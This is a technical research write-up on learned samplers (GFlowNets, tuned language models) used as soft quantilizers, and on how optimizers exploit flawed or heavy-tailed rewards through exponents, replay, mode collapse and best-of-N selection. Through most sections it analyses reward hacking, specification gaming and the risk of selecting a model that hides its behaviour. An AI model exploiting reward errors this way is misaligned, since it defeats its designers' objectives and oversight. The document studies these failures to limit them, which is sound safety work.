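| Varied (SubM) | Trajectory balance | 642 | 99.6% |
| Varied (SubM) | RapTB | 1,337 | 99.4% |
| Drawn from the full list | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 91.9% |
| Drawn from the full list | RapTB | 5,221 | 94.5% |

The choice of replayed texts mattered more than the choice of loss. Ordinary trajectory balance found about a thousand times as many expressions when it replayed texts from the full list as when it replayed high-scoring texts, so the network could represent a broad distribution. Real tasks don't come with such a list. PPO and GRPO were almost never correct on this task.

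Wang and colleagues also report KL divergences from the target, but these probably compare the frequencies of individual symbols instead of whole expressions. They report a divergence of 1.3 for a sampler that produced only five of the 6,400 expressions. If all the expressions had equal weight, that sampler's divergence over whole expressions would be at least ln(6,400/5), or 7.2.

In another test, the model completed molecules written as text, using up to 15 tokens. With ordinary trajectory balance, 86% of the valid molecules used five tokens or fewer, and only 1% used more than ten. With RapTB and varied replay, 70% used more than ten, and the average score was higher. The right lengths are harder to judge here because the reward includes the base model's probability of the text. That probability tends to fall with every added token, so the target itself may favour short molecules.

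Models trained with subtrajectory balance, the type of loss Hu's team had used, failed differently: they learned to avoid stopping. With replay of high-scoring samples, only 23% of their expressions were correct. On the molecule task, the problem persisted in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Small changes to a balance loss can have large effects too. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes a family of losses with a parameter α, where α = 1 is ordinary trajectory balance. In a molecule-building network, α = 0.75 gave more diverse molecules, while α = 1.2 led to mode collapse.

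### Comparing frequencies with the target

As in molecule design, most of these experiments measure how varied the outputs are, not whether their frequencies match the target distribution. If the target gives 90% of its probability to one solution method, a model that uses ten methods equally often will score higher on diversity than a perfect sampler.

Kulkarni's team compared output frequencies with a target, but only for broad categories. In their method, MaD-RL, the user specifies the share of outputs for each category, such as a fifth for each of five languages. Training then gives extra credit to answers from categories that are too rare in the current group. When the target was equal shares, the typical Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence with a maximum of 0.69) was below 0.008 on the two sets of maths problems. Across maths and programming, accuracy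 was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with tuning for correctness alone. In some runs, a requested category still made up less than 2% of outputs. The team did not test proportions within a category, such as how often each solution method appears among the Spanish solutions.

For many reasoning tasks, a stricter check would take little compute. If scores are 0 and 1, a program can draw answers from the base model, keep every correct one and keep each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). The answers it keeps follow π\* exactly. If the base model is right 5% of the time, each kept answer takes about twenty draws. Researchers could then compare how often each solution method appears in these answers and in the tuned model's. They could also check whether log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for all correct answers to a question, as the formula for π\* requires. The check becomes impractical when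 the base model solves a problem only once in a million tries.

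## Using a learned sampler as a soft quantilizer

Ordinary tuning of a language model starts from a base distribution over texts and shifts probability towards texts with high scores. Taylor's quantilizer also combines a base distribution with a score, but it limits how much more likely any option can become. If the options are written plans, a GFlowNet or a language model could in principle learn to sample them as a quantilizer would.

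### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The base distribution γ gives each plan x a probability γ(x) and comes from a source that people trust to be mostly harmless, such as the plans humans would write for the same task. A quantilizer ranks the plans by their estimated utility U(x), keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them in proportion to γ. Each plan it keeps has probability γ(x)/q, except that a plan on the boundary may get less, and all other plans have probability zero. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the plans the base can produce.

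No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, and write Q for the quantilizer's distribution. Multiplying Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q.

A quantilizer limits expected harm even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. According to MIRI, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much.

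Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all procedures that never make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. Expected utility is highest when the best plan gets as much probability as this limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. The limit is also necessary, because if a procedure makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely, a cost that falls only on that plan breaks the guarantee.

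This rules out some natural alternatives. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers a planner that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and the logarithm of base probability. This planner usually chooses a single plan. If that plan has a base probability of one in a billion, choosing it makes it a billion times as likely.

The guarantee covers hidden costs, but hidden benefits can undermine it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of a plan into U and a hidden part I. Suppose 99% of plans drawn from γ have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 990, so I averages zero. If the 1% have the highest estimated utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from them and incurs the hidden loss of 990 every time. Carey proved that the quantilizer has the best guarantee if hidden benefits have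 an upper limit. If neither benefits nor losses have a limit, only pure imitation of γ has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer in between.

### Putting the base distribution into the reward

A GFlowNet whose reward depends only on utility is not a quantilizer. Its implicit base is uniform over all finished plans, including bizarre ones that no human would write, and nobody has vetted that base. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) identifies this kind of sampling with Luce's rule from choice theory, under which an agent picks each strategy in proportion to its payoff. A true quantilizer with a uniform base, one of the decision rules in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), has a guarantee only relative to a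 uniform draw.

A uniform base also depends on what the designer counts as one option. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give an example with two states. One has a true reward of almost 1. The other is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A single action leads to the good state and many actions lead to the corrupt one, so an agent that samples actions with a softmax spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. An agent that picks evenly between the two states spends only half its time there. If high-reward states are plentiful and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, quantilizing over states loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. Quantilizing over plans gives no such guarantee, because thousands of plans may lead to the same corrupt state.

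Including γ in the reward fixes this. Let R(x) = γ(x) if U(x) is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The normalizing constant Z is then the total base probability of the plans that meet the threshold, which is q, and a perfect proportional sampler is exactly a quantilizer. This is Bayesian inference with γ as the prior and meeting the threshold as the evidence.

A reward of zero causes trouble in training, because trajectory balance divides by R(x). Whitammer and colleagues assume positive rewards for this reason, though they note that small smoothing constants can relax the assumption. Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* replaces the cut-off with a smooth weight:

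R(x) = γ(x) × σ((U(x) − t)/α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The weight is close to 0 well below the threshold, one half at the threshold, and close to 1 well above it. The parameter α sets the width of the transition. Kolb suggests reducing α during training, which makes the weight approach the hard cut-off.

The guarantee also holds for the smooth version. With weight w(x), the target probability is γ(x)w(x)/Z, where Z is now the average weight under γ. Since w(x) is at most 1, no plan is more than 1/Z times as likely as under γ, so the expected cost is at most E_γ[c]/Z. The proof is the same as before, with Z in place of q.

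Trajectory balance also learns Z_θ, an estimate of Z. If training ends with Z_θ = 0.01, the cost factor is estimated at about 100. But Z_θ may be wrong, and if it is too high, the guarantee looks stronger than it is. Averaging w over plans drawn from γ is a safer check. With a hard cut-off and q = 0.01, about 100 of 10,000 base plans will pass, which is enough to estimate Z to within roughly 10%.

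### Hard, smooth and exponential weights

Consider four plans, one of which exploits an error in the utility estimate. The threshold is 2.5, α is 0.25, and the exponential weight is exp(U), which corresponds to a temperature of 1:

| Plan | Base probability | Estimated utility | Hard cut-off | Smooth weight | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.102 | almost 0 |
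| Good | 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 0.493 | almost 0 |
| Excellent | 0.009999 | 3 | 0.9999 | 0.405 | almost 0 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.9999997 |
| Limit on how much likelier a plan can become | | | 100 times | 46 times | none in general |

Leaving γ out of the smooth reward would give the exploit half the probability.

Ordinary KL-regularized tuning uses the exponential weight. Without the exploit, this weight would be the mildest of the three and would still choose the ordinary plan 74% of the time. But it is unbounded if utility is unbounded, so a single large overestimate can outweigh everything else. If all scores are between 0 and 1, the density ratio (a plan's new probability divided by its base probability) cannot exceed exp(1/T), which is about 22,000 at T = 0.1 and about 10^434 at T = 0.001.

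The smooth quantilizer has an average estimated utility of 2.30, while a hard quantilizer with the same limit of 46 would have 2.46. The designer's choice of threshold also matters. Kolb points out that the smooth weight turns into the exponential one as t goes to infinity. The bound of 1/Z still holds, but Z becomes so small that the bound is useless.

Existing training methods need little change. The logarithm of the smooth weight rises almost linearly below the threshold and levels off at zero above it, so Kolb describes the method as smoothly capping the return. The soft quantilizer is the optimum of KL-regularized tuning with this capped score and β = 1.

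### What sampler error does to the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the exact target distribution, and a trained network only approximates it. Suppose costs lie between 0 and C and the network's total variation distance (TV) from the target is ε. The network gives some plans too much probability, and the total excess is ε. In the worst case all of it falls on plans with cost C, so

expected cost ≤ E_γ[c]/Z + εC.

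Suppose a catastrophic plan has a base probability of 10⁻⁶ and a harm of 1, and every other plan is harmless. With q = 0.01, an exact quantilizer has an expected harm of at most 10⁻⁴. With a sampler whose TV error is ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.0201, about 200 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from that error. A TV of 0.02 would be a good result on the small test problems, and nobody can measure TV directly on large ones. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁴ would require a training loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, even with ideal coverage.

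This worst case is easier to detect than a missing mode. If the network draws the catastrophic plan about once in 50 draws instead of once in 10,000, the logarithm inside the balance loss is off by ln 200, or 5.3, which adds about 0.56 to the average loss. A plan that the network draws too rarely adds almost nothing. The cost guarantee depends only on errors that show up in the network's own draws, because it limits how likely plans can become and doesn't require the network to find them all.

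A simple rejection step can enforce the limit. Let p(x) be the network's probability of drawing x, and choose a limit K, such as 100. After each draw, the program keeps the plan with probability

min(1, K γ(x)/p(x)),

and otherwise draws again. If it keeps a fraction A of the draws, every plan ends up with probability at most Kγ(x)/A. In the example, a TV of 0.02 means that A is at least 0.98. The catastrophic plan's probability is then at most 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, instead of 0.0201.

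This bound does not depend on Z_θ or require a small training loss. A poor network makes A smaller, and the program can estimate A from the network's own draws. If several trajectories lead to the same plan, the program can compare P_F(τ) with K γ(x) P_B(τ | x) for the trajectory it drew. Summing over trajectories gives the same bound, although the program may reject more draws.

The rejection step cannot add plans that the network never draws, so its output may be less useful or less varied than a true quantilizer's. It also requires the numerical value of γ(x). If designers have only a collection of human plans, they must train a second model on those plans to estimate γ(x). If that model makes a harmful plan a thousand times too likely, the rejection step will not correct the error.

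To correct the network's errors more fully, the program can draw many plans from it and pick one with probability proportional to its importance weight, R(x)/p(x). *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies how many draws such a selection needs to come within a TV of ε of its target. The number depends on how far the target's probabilities can exceed those of the distribution being sampled. If the network gives zero probability to plans that make up 10% of the target, no number of draws can bring the TV below 0.1.

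### Learning helps most where the guarantee is weakest

A program can quantilize without a learned sampler by drawing plans from γ until one passes the threshold, which takes 1/q draws on average. The accepted plan follows the quantilizer's distribution exactly.

If the threshold is unknown, the program can draw N plans and keep the best. Each plan has only N chances to be drawn, so this makes it at most N times as likely as under γ. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution. When individual plans are rare and no two score the same, it weights each plan by u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of base plans that score lower. This weight is at most 1 and averages 1/N, so best-of-N is a form of soft quantilization with Z = 1/N. The best of 100 plans beats 99.0% of the base on average, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which has the same 100-fold limit, beats 99.5%.

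Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this is a poor bargain. Selecting the top fraction q provides only log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, but the number of draws grows as 1/q. The last column below gives the guarantee for the catastrophic plan with a base probability of 10⁻⁶:

| q | Average number of base draws | Bits of optimization | Largest possible probability of the catastrophic plan |
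|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

A learned sampler has little to offer at q = 0.1, because drawing from the base is already easy. Learning could save a million draws per plan at q = 10⁻⁶, but the guarantee then no longer rules anything out, and the quantilizer might choose the catastrophic plan every time. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful.

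Better algorithms cannot fully escape this trade-off. If the utility estimate has a root-mean-square error of e under γ, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on the quantilizer's plans is at most e/√q. With e = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at q = 0.01 and 10 at q = 10⁻⁶. The second bound is uninformative if utilities lie between 0 and 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related lower bound for choosing a language model's answer with an imperfect score. It measures how far a policy departs from the base by the policy's coverage C, the average density ratio under that policy, which is 1/q for a hard quantilizer. Any selection method, however much computation it uses, will in some cases do worse than some policy with coverage C by at least ¼e√C.

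Huang and colleagues also showed that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, even as the estimated score kept rising. They proposed a form of rejection sampling with a penalty on large density ratios. Its accuracy levelled off instead of falling, because beyond a certain point extra draws no longer increased the optimization pressure.

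#### Expensive evaluations

A learned sampler is most useful when q is moderate and the utility estimate takes a long time to compute. If each evaluation needs an hour of simulation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 hours per plan. A network trained on 100,000 evaluations would therefore use the same total simulation time as the quantilizer for 1,000 plans, and could then produce more without any further simulation. The rejection step that corrects for sampler error adds little computation, because it uses p(x) and γ(x) but not U(x).

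This saving is real only if someone needs 1,000 plans. Few people need that many for a single task, so the network would have to take a task description as input and generalize to new tasks, where its errors may be larger than on the tasks it trained on. The rejection step still works if γ is a language model that also takes the task as input. It may discard many more draws, but that is at least a sign to the user that the network is doing badly.

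#### Repeated use

Amortization is worthwhile only over many uses, and risk accumulates with each use. If each plan has an expected cost of up to 10⁻⁴, then 1,000 plans have a total expected cost of up to 0.1, and 10,000 plans up to 1. Drawing directly from γ and keeping the plans that pass carries the same risk per plan, but it doesn't take many uses to be worthwhile.

These totals assume that the harms from separate plans add up. If the harm comes from a combination of plans, the limits multiply. Two separate decisions with q = 0.01 can make a particular harmful pair 10,000 times as likely as under γ. Quantilizing the pair as a single plan would keep the factor at 100. MIRI likewise reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

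A safer base would ease the dilemma. If γ produced catastrophic plans with a total probability of 10⁻¹², even q = 10⁻⁶ would keep the risk per plan at or below one in a million. But confirming such a low rate by inspection would require checking about 3 × 10¹² base plans and finding no catastrophic ones, so a designer would need some other reason to trust the base that much.

### When a plan's results depend on chance

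So far U(x) has been a fixed number for each plan. In many environments the same plan can turn out well or badly, so it matters whether the threshold applies to the plan's expected utility or to its actual outcome.

Suppose plan A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while plan B always gives 9. The base distribution picks each plan half the time, and the threshold is 10. Every past attempt that reached the threshold used plan A. A sampler trained to reproduce those attempts would always choose A, but its average reward would be 1 instead of 9 because it can't reproduce the luck that made them succeed. With other thresholds, the same method can be too cautious. Kolb identifies this problem for quantilization over whole trajectories, which include the environment's responses.

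Taylor's definition avoids the problem because it ranks options by expected utility. A sampler of written plans can do the same if a simulator runs each plan many times and averages the results. Kolb considers this infeasible when the agent chooses its actions one at a time in response to events, since the options are then complete policies. An adapted version of soft Q-learning would avoid excessive risk-taking, but Kolb expects it to need further adjustments.

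GFlowNets for stochastic environments do not automatically solve this. In *Expected flow networks*, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the expected reward that follows. If the reward is 1 for reaching the threshold and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of success, and the agent still always chooses plan A.

Noise in the simulator's average is a smaller problem. Jain and colleagues note that the squared losses of GFlowNets can work with a log-reward that is noisy but correct on average. Here, the logarithm of the smooth weight curves downwards as a function of U, so noise in U makes it too low on average. Plans with noisy estimates therefore lose some probability. The effective weight is still at most 1, so the guarantee holds with a correspondingly lower Z.

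### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have trained a GFlowNet as a quantilizer, though several experiments have tested parts of the idea. Kolb's proposal describes tests in which a program optimizes a flawed reward while the researchers track the true one, but reports no results. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

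The closest work on planning with a GFlowNet is *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026). Its network builds a plan for a conversation one strategy at a time, with a reward that combines the plan's usefulness with its estimated probability of staying safe. The program uses the sampled plans to score each possible next response, then picks the highest-scoring one. Because this last step maximizes the score, the method doesn't have a quantilizer's guarantee, even if the network samples perfectly.

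Sessa and colleagues came closer to a learned soft quantilizer, although they did not present it as one. They trained language models to imitate the best-of-N distribution, so that a single draw would match the best of N. In a summarization test with N = 8, they compared training on the forward KL divergence, the reverse KL divergence and an equal mixture of both. The mixture reduced both divergences from the target. But they estimated each divergence from 32 samples per prompt, too few to show whether the model draws a one-in-a-million text too often.

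Large values of N make the target very sensitive to errors in a text's rank. With N = 1,000, a text that beats 99% of the base has a weight of 0.00004. If the program overestimates its rank as 99.9%, the weight becomes 0.37. To avoid this, Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-2 in each round, then use it as the base for the next. If every round were exact, ten rounds would equal best-of-1,024 and twenty rounds best-of-1,048,576. Each round looks mild, but the limit on the density ratio relative to the original base doubles every time.

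Carey tested quantilizers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. The three tasks were driving a car up a hill, controlling a simulated hopping robot and playing a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. For example, the hopper's reward was how far it leaned forward, while its true score depended on how long and how far it hopped. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the flawed reward gave poor true scores, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks.

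Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, and quantilization did no better than imitation there. This may be because the top 1% of its 380 recorded games is only about four games. The hopper networks moved each joint by the average of the predicted movements instead of drawing a movement at random, so they were not sampling from the quantilizer's distribution. Their success therefore supports imitating good demonstrations more than it supports the guarantee.

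Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. The program either took the sequence with the highest score or drew one at random with exponential weights. Exponential weighting can make a sequence at most 75 times as likely as it was under the policy, because it picks from at most 75 of the policy's draws.

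The results below are averages over 60 tasks. The soft rule's sharpness was the most favourable setting that the team highlighted for each type of error:

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, best of 75 | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
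| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and violated a safety rule in 10.3%. Very soft selection lost most of the improvement. No setting was best for every type of simulator error, so someone who didn't know how the simulator was wrong could not be sure of choosing a good setting.

These results support moderate optimization more than they support the 1/q guarantee. An episode could contain up to 40 selections, so the limit of 75 applied to each selection but gave no useful limit for the whole episode. Violations were also common under the base policy, whereas the guarantee matters most for rare catastrophes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that soft best-of-n reduces the harm from selecting overestimated options in a simpler simulation with a flawed score. Neither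 experiment trained a network to reproduce the soft distribution, so neither measured how much harm sampler error would add.

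## How strong optimization can return

A soft quantilizer with a limit of 100 should make no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. Ordinary choices in training and using the sampler can raise the actual factor by orders of magnitude, even if the quantilizer's settings stay the same.

### Sharper rewards and greedier steps

The most direct way for strong optimization to return is to raise the reward to a power. If two objects have rewards of 1 and 2, a proportional sampler draws the second twice as often. With an exponent of 32, it draws the second about 4 billion (2^32) times as often. *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (Chen and Mauch, 2024) describes a higher exponent as the conventional way to find high-reward candidates. The original molecule experiment used an exponent of 10.

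Designers have a good reason to raise the reward to a power. *QGFN* (2024) gives the example of a million molecules with reward 0.9 and a dozen with reward 1. A perfect proportional sampler draws one of the dozen only about once in 75,000 tries. An exponent of about 108 would give the dozen half the probability, but it would also make an object with reward 1 more than 10^32 times as likely as an object with reward 0.5.

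In the earlier example of a soft quantilizer with four plans, the smooth weights made no plan more than 46 times as likely as under γ, and the plan that exploits an error had a probability of 0.005%. Raising the weights to the power 32 increases the limit to about 5,800 times and the exploit's probability to 0.6%. The bound of 1/Z still holds, but Z is much smaller, so a designer who changes the exponent has to estimate Z again.

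Chen and Mauch avoid choosing an exponent. Their network learns its own reward from comparisons that show only which of two objects is better. If the objects have ranks from 0 (worst) to n (best) and the learned reward must lie between 1/c and 1, the best fit gives the object of rank i a reward of

c^(i/n − 1).

For four objects and c = 1,000, the rewards are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the sampler draws the best object with probability 0.90. For c = 1,000,000, that probability is 0.99. Because c rises towards infinity during training, the sampler explores widely at first and concentrates on the best objects later. On five design problems, the method found more of the best candidates than the methods it was compared with. But it has no fixed stopping point short of maximization, and a tiny difference in score eventually counts as much as a large one. Fixing c would limit the strength of optimization,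 because no object could then be more than c times as likely as under a uniform draw.

*QGFN* keeps an ordinary GFlowNet and trains a second network to predict the average reward that follows each building step. With probability p, one version takes the step with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise it follows the GFlowNet. Another removes the steps whose predicted reward is below a fraction p of the highest. On the standard molecule problem, the average reward was 0.78 with trajectory balance, 0.95 with the first version and 0.97 with the second. The molecules were about as varied as before.

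A user can change p after training, so testing the trained GFlowNet alone reveals little about the combined sampler, and the check has to use the probabilities of the mixed policy. If p is 0.4 and a plan has eight steps, the plan that follows the highest prediction at every step has a probability of at least 0.4^8, or about 0.00066. If the GFlowNet gave that plan a probability of one in a billion, greedy mixing has made it at least 650,000 times as likely.

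### Training on the best plans found so far

Many training schemes favour high-reward objects without changing the reward. They replay the best objects from earlier rounds, improve them through small changes (local search), or combine parts of good objects and discard the poor ones (evolutionary search). These methods leave the ideal solution of a balance loss unchanged only if training also covers all the other objects.

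If training uses only replayed plans, and those plans account for only 1% of the target probability, a sampler can reach zero loss by drawing only those plans in the right proportions. Each is then 100 times as likely as it should be, so a quantilizer's limit of 100 times the base probability becomes 10,000 times. In the arithmetic task described earlier, replaying high-scoring texts left a language model producing only 5 of the roughly 6,400 correct expressions.

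A quantilizer has an advantage over most GFlowNets because its designer can sample exactly from the target, by drawing plans from γ and keeping each with probability equal to its weight. If Z is 0.01, collecting 1,000 target plans takes about 100,000 base draws, each with a utility estimate. The balance loss on those plans will be large if training has neglected them. The designer can also use them to run the test by Lei and colleagues, which needs draws from the target. When Z is very small, the check requires a very large number of base draws and utility estimates.

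Mode collapse also raises the limit, from 1/q to 1/(qf) if the sampler reaches only a fraction f of the target probability and is accurate within that part. Xu's one-peak sampler missed 87% of its target. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the same defect could make a plan about 770 times as likely as under γ, as if q were 0.0013. It would not gain the higher utility of a quantilizer with that q, because the plans it still reaches may be the easiest to find rather than the best.

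A designer can detect a collapse like this by comparing two estimates of Z. The average importance weight over the sampler's own draws estimates only the part of Z that the sampler reaches, while the average weight over draws from γ estimates all of it. In the example, the first estimate would be about 0.0013 and the second about 0.01.

### Picking winners afterwards

Choosing among the outputs of a perfectly calibrated sampler can still amount to strong optimization. If a user draws N plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated utility, a plan's probability can rise by a further factor of up to N beyond the sampler's own limit. The catastrophic plan from the earlier example, with a base probability of 10⁻⁶, can reach 10⁻⁴ under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If it also has the highest estimated utility of all plans, a user who picks the best of 100 draws will carry it out about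 1% of the time.

KL divergence can understate how strongly picking the best of N candidates optimizes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the divergence of best-of-N from the distribution it draws from. For N = 100, the bound is only 3.6, although the selection can make a plan 100 times as likely. A practical check is to count every candidate scored before the choice, including drafts that a person looked at and rejected.

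The factors also multiply across repeated decisions. Twenty linked decisions with q = 0.5 allow a factor of only 2 each, but together they can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely. In the robot-arm experiment, 40 selections from 75 candidates each would allow a factor of about 10^75. To keep the total factor at 100 across 20 decisions, each decision needs a q of about 0.79, which is close to plain imitation. A designer can enforce such a limit by capping the product of the 1/q factors for the whole task and dividing that allowance among the decisions.

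The limit on optimization also applies only to the plan, and a plan may create something that optimizes harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to use quantilization in the agents it builds. If humans sometimes solve a task by running a powerful search program, the base distribution γ will include plans that do so. Reviewers would have to check what a plan would create or run.

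Choosing among trained networks is a less visible form of selection. Suppose a team trains 20 samplers on the four-object list and keeps the one with the highest average reward. An accurate sampler averages 3.0, while the collapsed sampler described earlier averages 3.6. If each run has a 5% chance of collapsing this way and is otherwise accurate, the team has a 64% chance of keeping a collapsed sampler.

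In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar risk, that a developer who chooses the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms may accidentally choose one that hides its behaviour better. The researchers expect this effect to be minor in practice. For a quantilizer, closeness to exact samples from the target distribution is a better criterion than a high score, because a sampler whose average utility is well above that of the exact samples is just as wrong as one whose average is well below.

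Small factors compound quickly. If q = 0.1, the network covers half its target and the user takes the best of ten draws, the limit is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 for one decision and 200² = 40,000 for two linked decisions. The rejection step described earlier reduces the damage from exponents, replay and collapse because it compares each plan's actual probability with γ, but it does not protect against selection that happens afterward.

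### When the reward is wrong

Estimated utilities contain errors. Bengio and colleagues note that a GFlowNet trained on a learned reward model depends on that model's quality. The reward model in turn learns from objects that the sampler proposes, so neither can correct the other's errors on kinds of objects the sampler never proposes.

Proportional sampling can fail when a low exponent lets large numbers of poor objects crowd out the good ones. A reward floor can have the same effect. Yu suggests a minimum reward threshold to make training more robust to noise. If a program raises every reward below 0.01 to 0.01, a million worthless objects have a total reward of 10,000, while a hundred good objects with reward 1 have a total of 100. The sampler then draws a worthless object 99% of the time. A trusted base distribution helps because it gives most worthless objects very little probability.

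A high exponent magnifies individual overestimates instead. In the example with a dozen excellent molecules, suppose one bad molecule has an estimated reward of 1.1. At an exponent of 108, the bad molecule gets 99.9% of the probability. If the program caps rewards at 1, it gets about 4%.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the scores look sensible on ordinary outputs. A base model produces two common outputs 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model also responds to a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score. Applying different selection rules to these numbers gives:

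| Rule | Probability of the rare output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Moderate selection improves on the base, and strong selection does worse than no selection at all.

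Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges, and they optimized against a learned imitation of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the true gain from reinforcement learning as

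R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at e times that distance, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The formula also fits methods that tune a model directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fits about as well.

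A 2026 study asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the true gain over the base is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the base, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), more optimization has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors.

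Their experiments support the dependence on data. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the peak true gain. Best-of-N and exponential weights gave nearly the same fit. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this square root by only about 40%.

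The KL divergence of a hard quantilizer from its base is log(1/q), so the same rule suggests a q no smaller than about 1/(pM), or one in 10,000 with 10,000 relevant comparisons. But this rule concerns average performance. If one base plan in a million were catastrophic, a q that small would be far too risky.

Finding the right setting by experiment is difficult. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality may begin to fall while the measured reward is still rising, so a developer needs a separate, protected source of evidence about quality. According to *MONA* (2025), a paper on limiting reward hacking, it is hard to judge how strongly to restrain an agent if the overseer cannot detect the hacking. Even when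 the limit is well chosen, less optimization pressure does not fix an unreliable reward, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) stresses.

### Rare, enormous errors

The normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens with heavy-tailed distributions, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In the paper, the estimated reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

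If rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can provably have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. Suppose that under the base, the chance that the reward is too high by more than x is 1/x². An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁴ adds at least 100 to the average reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.002. It behaves like the base 99.99% of the time and exploits the error the rest of the time.

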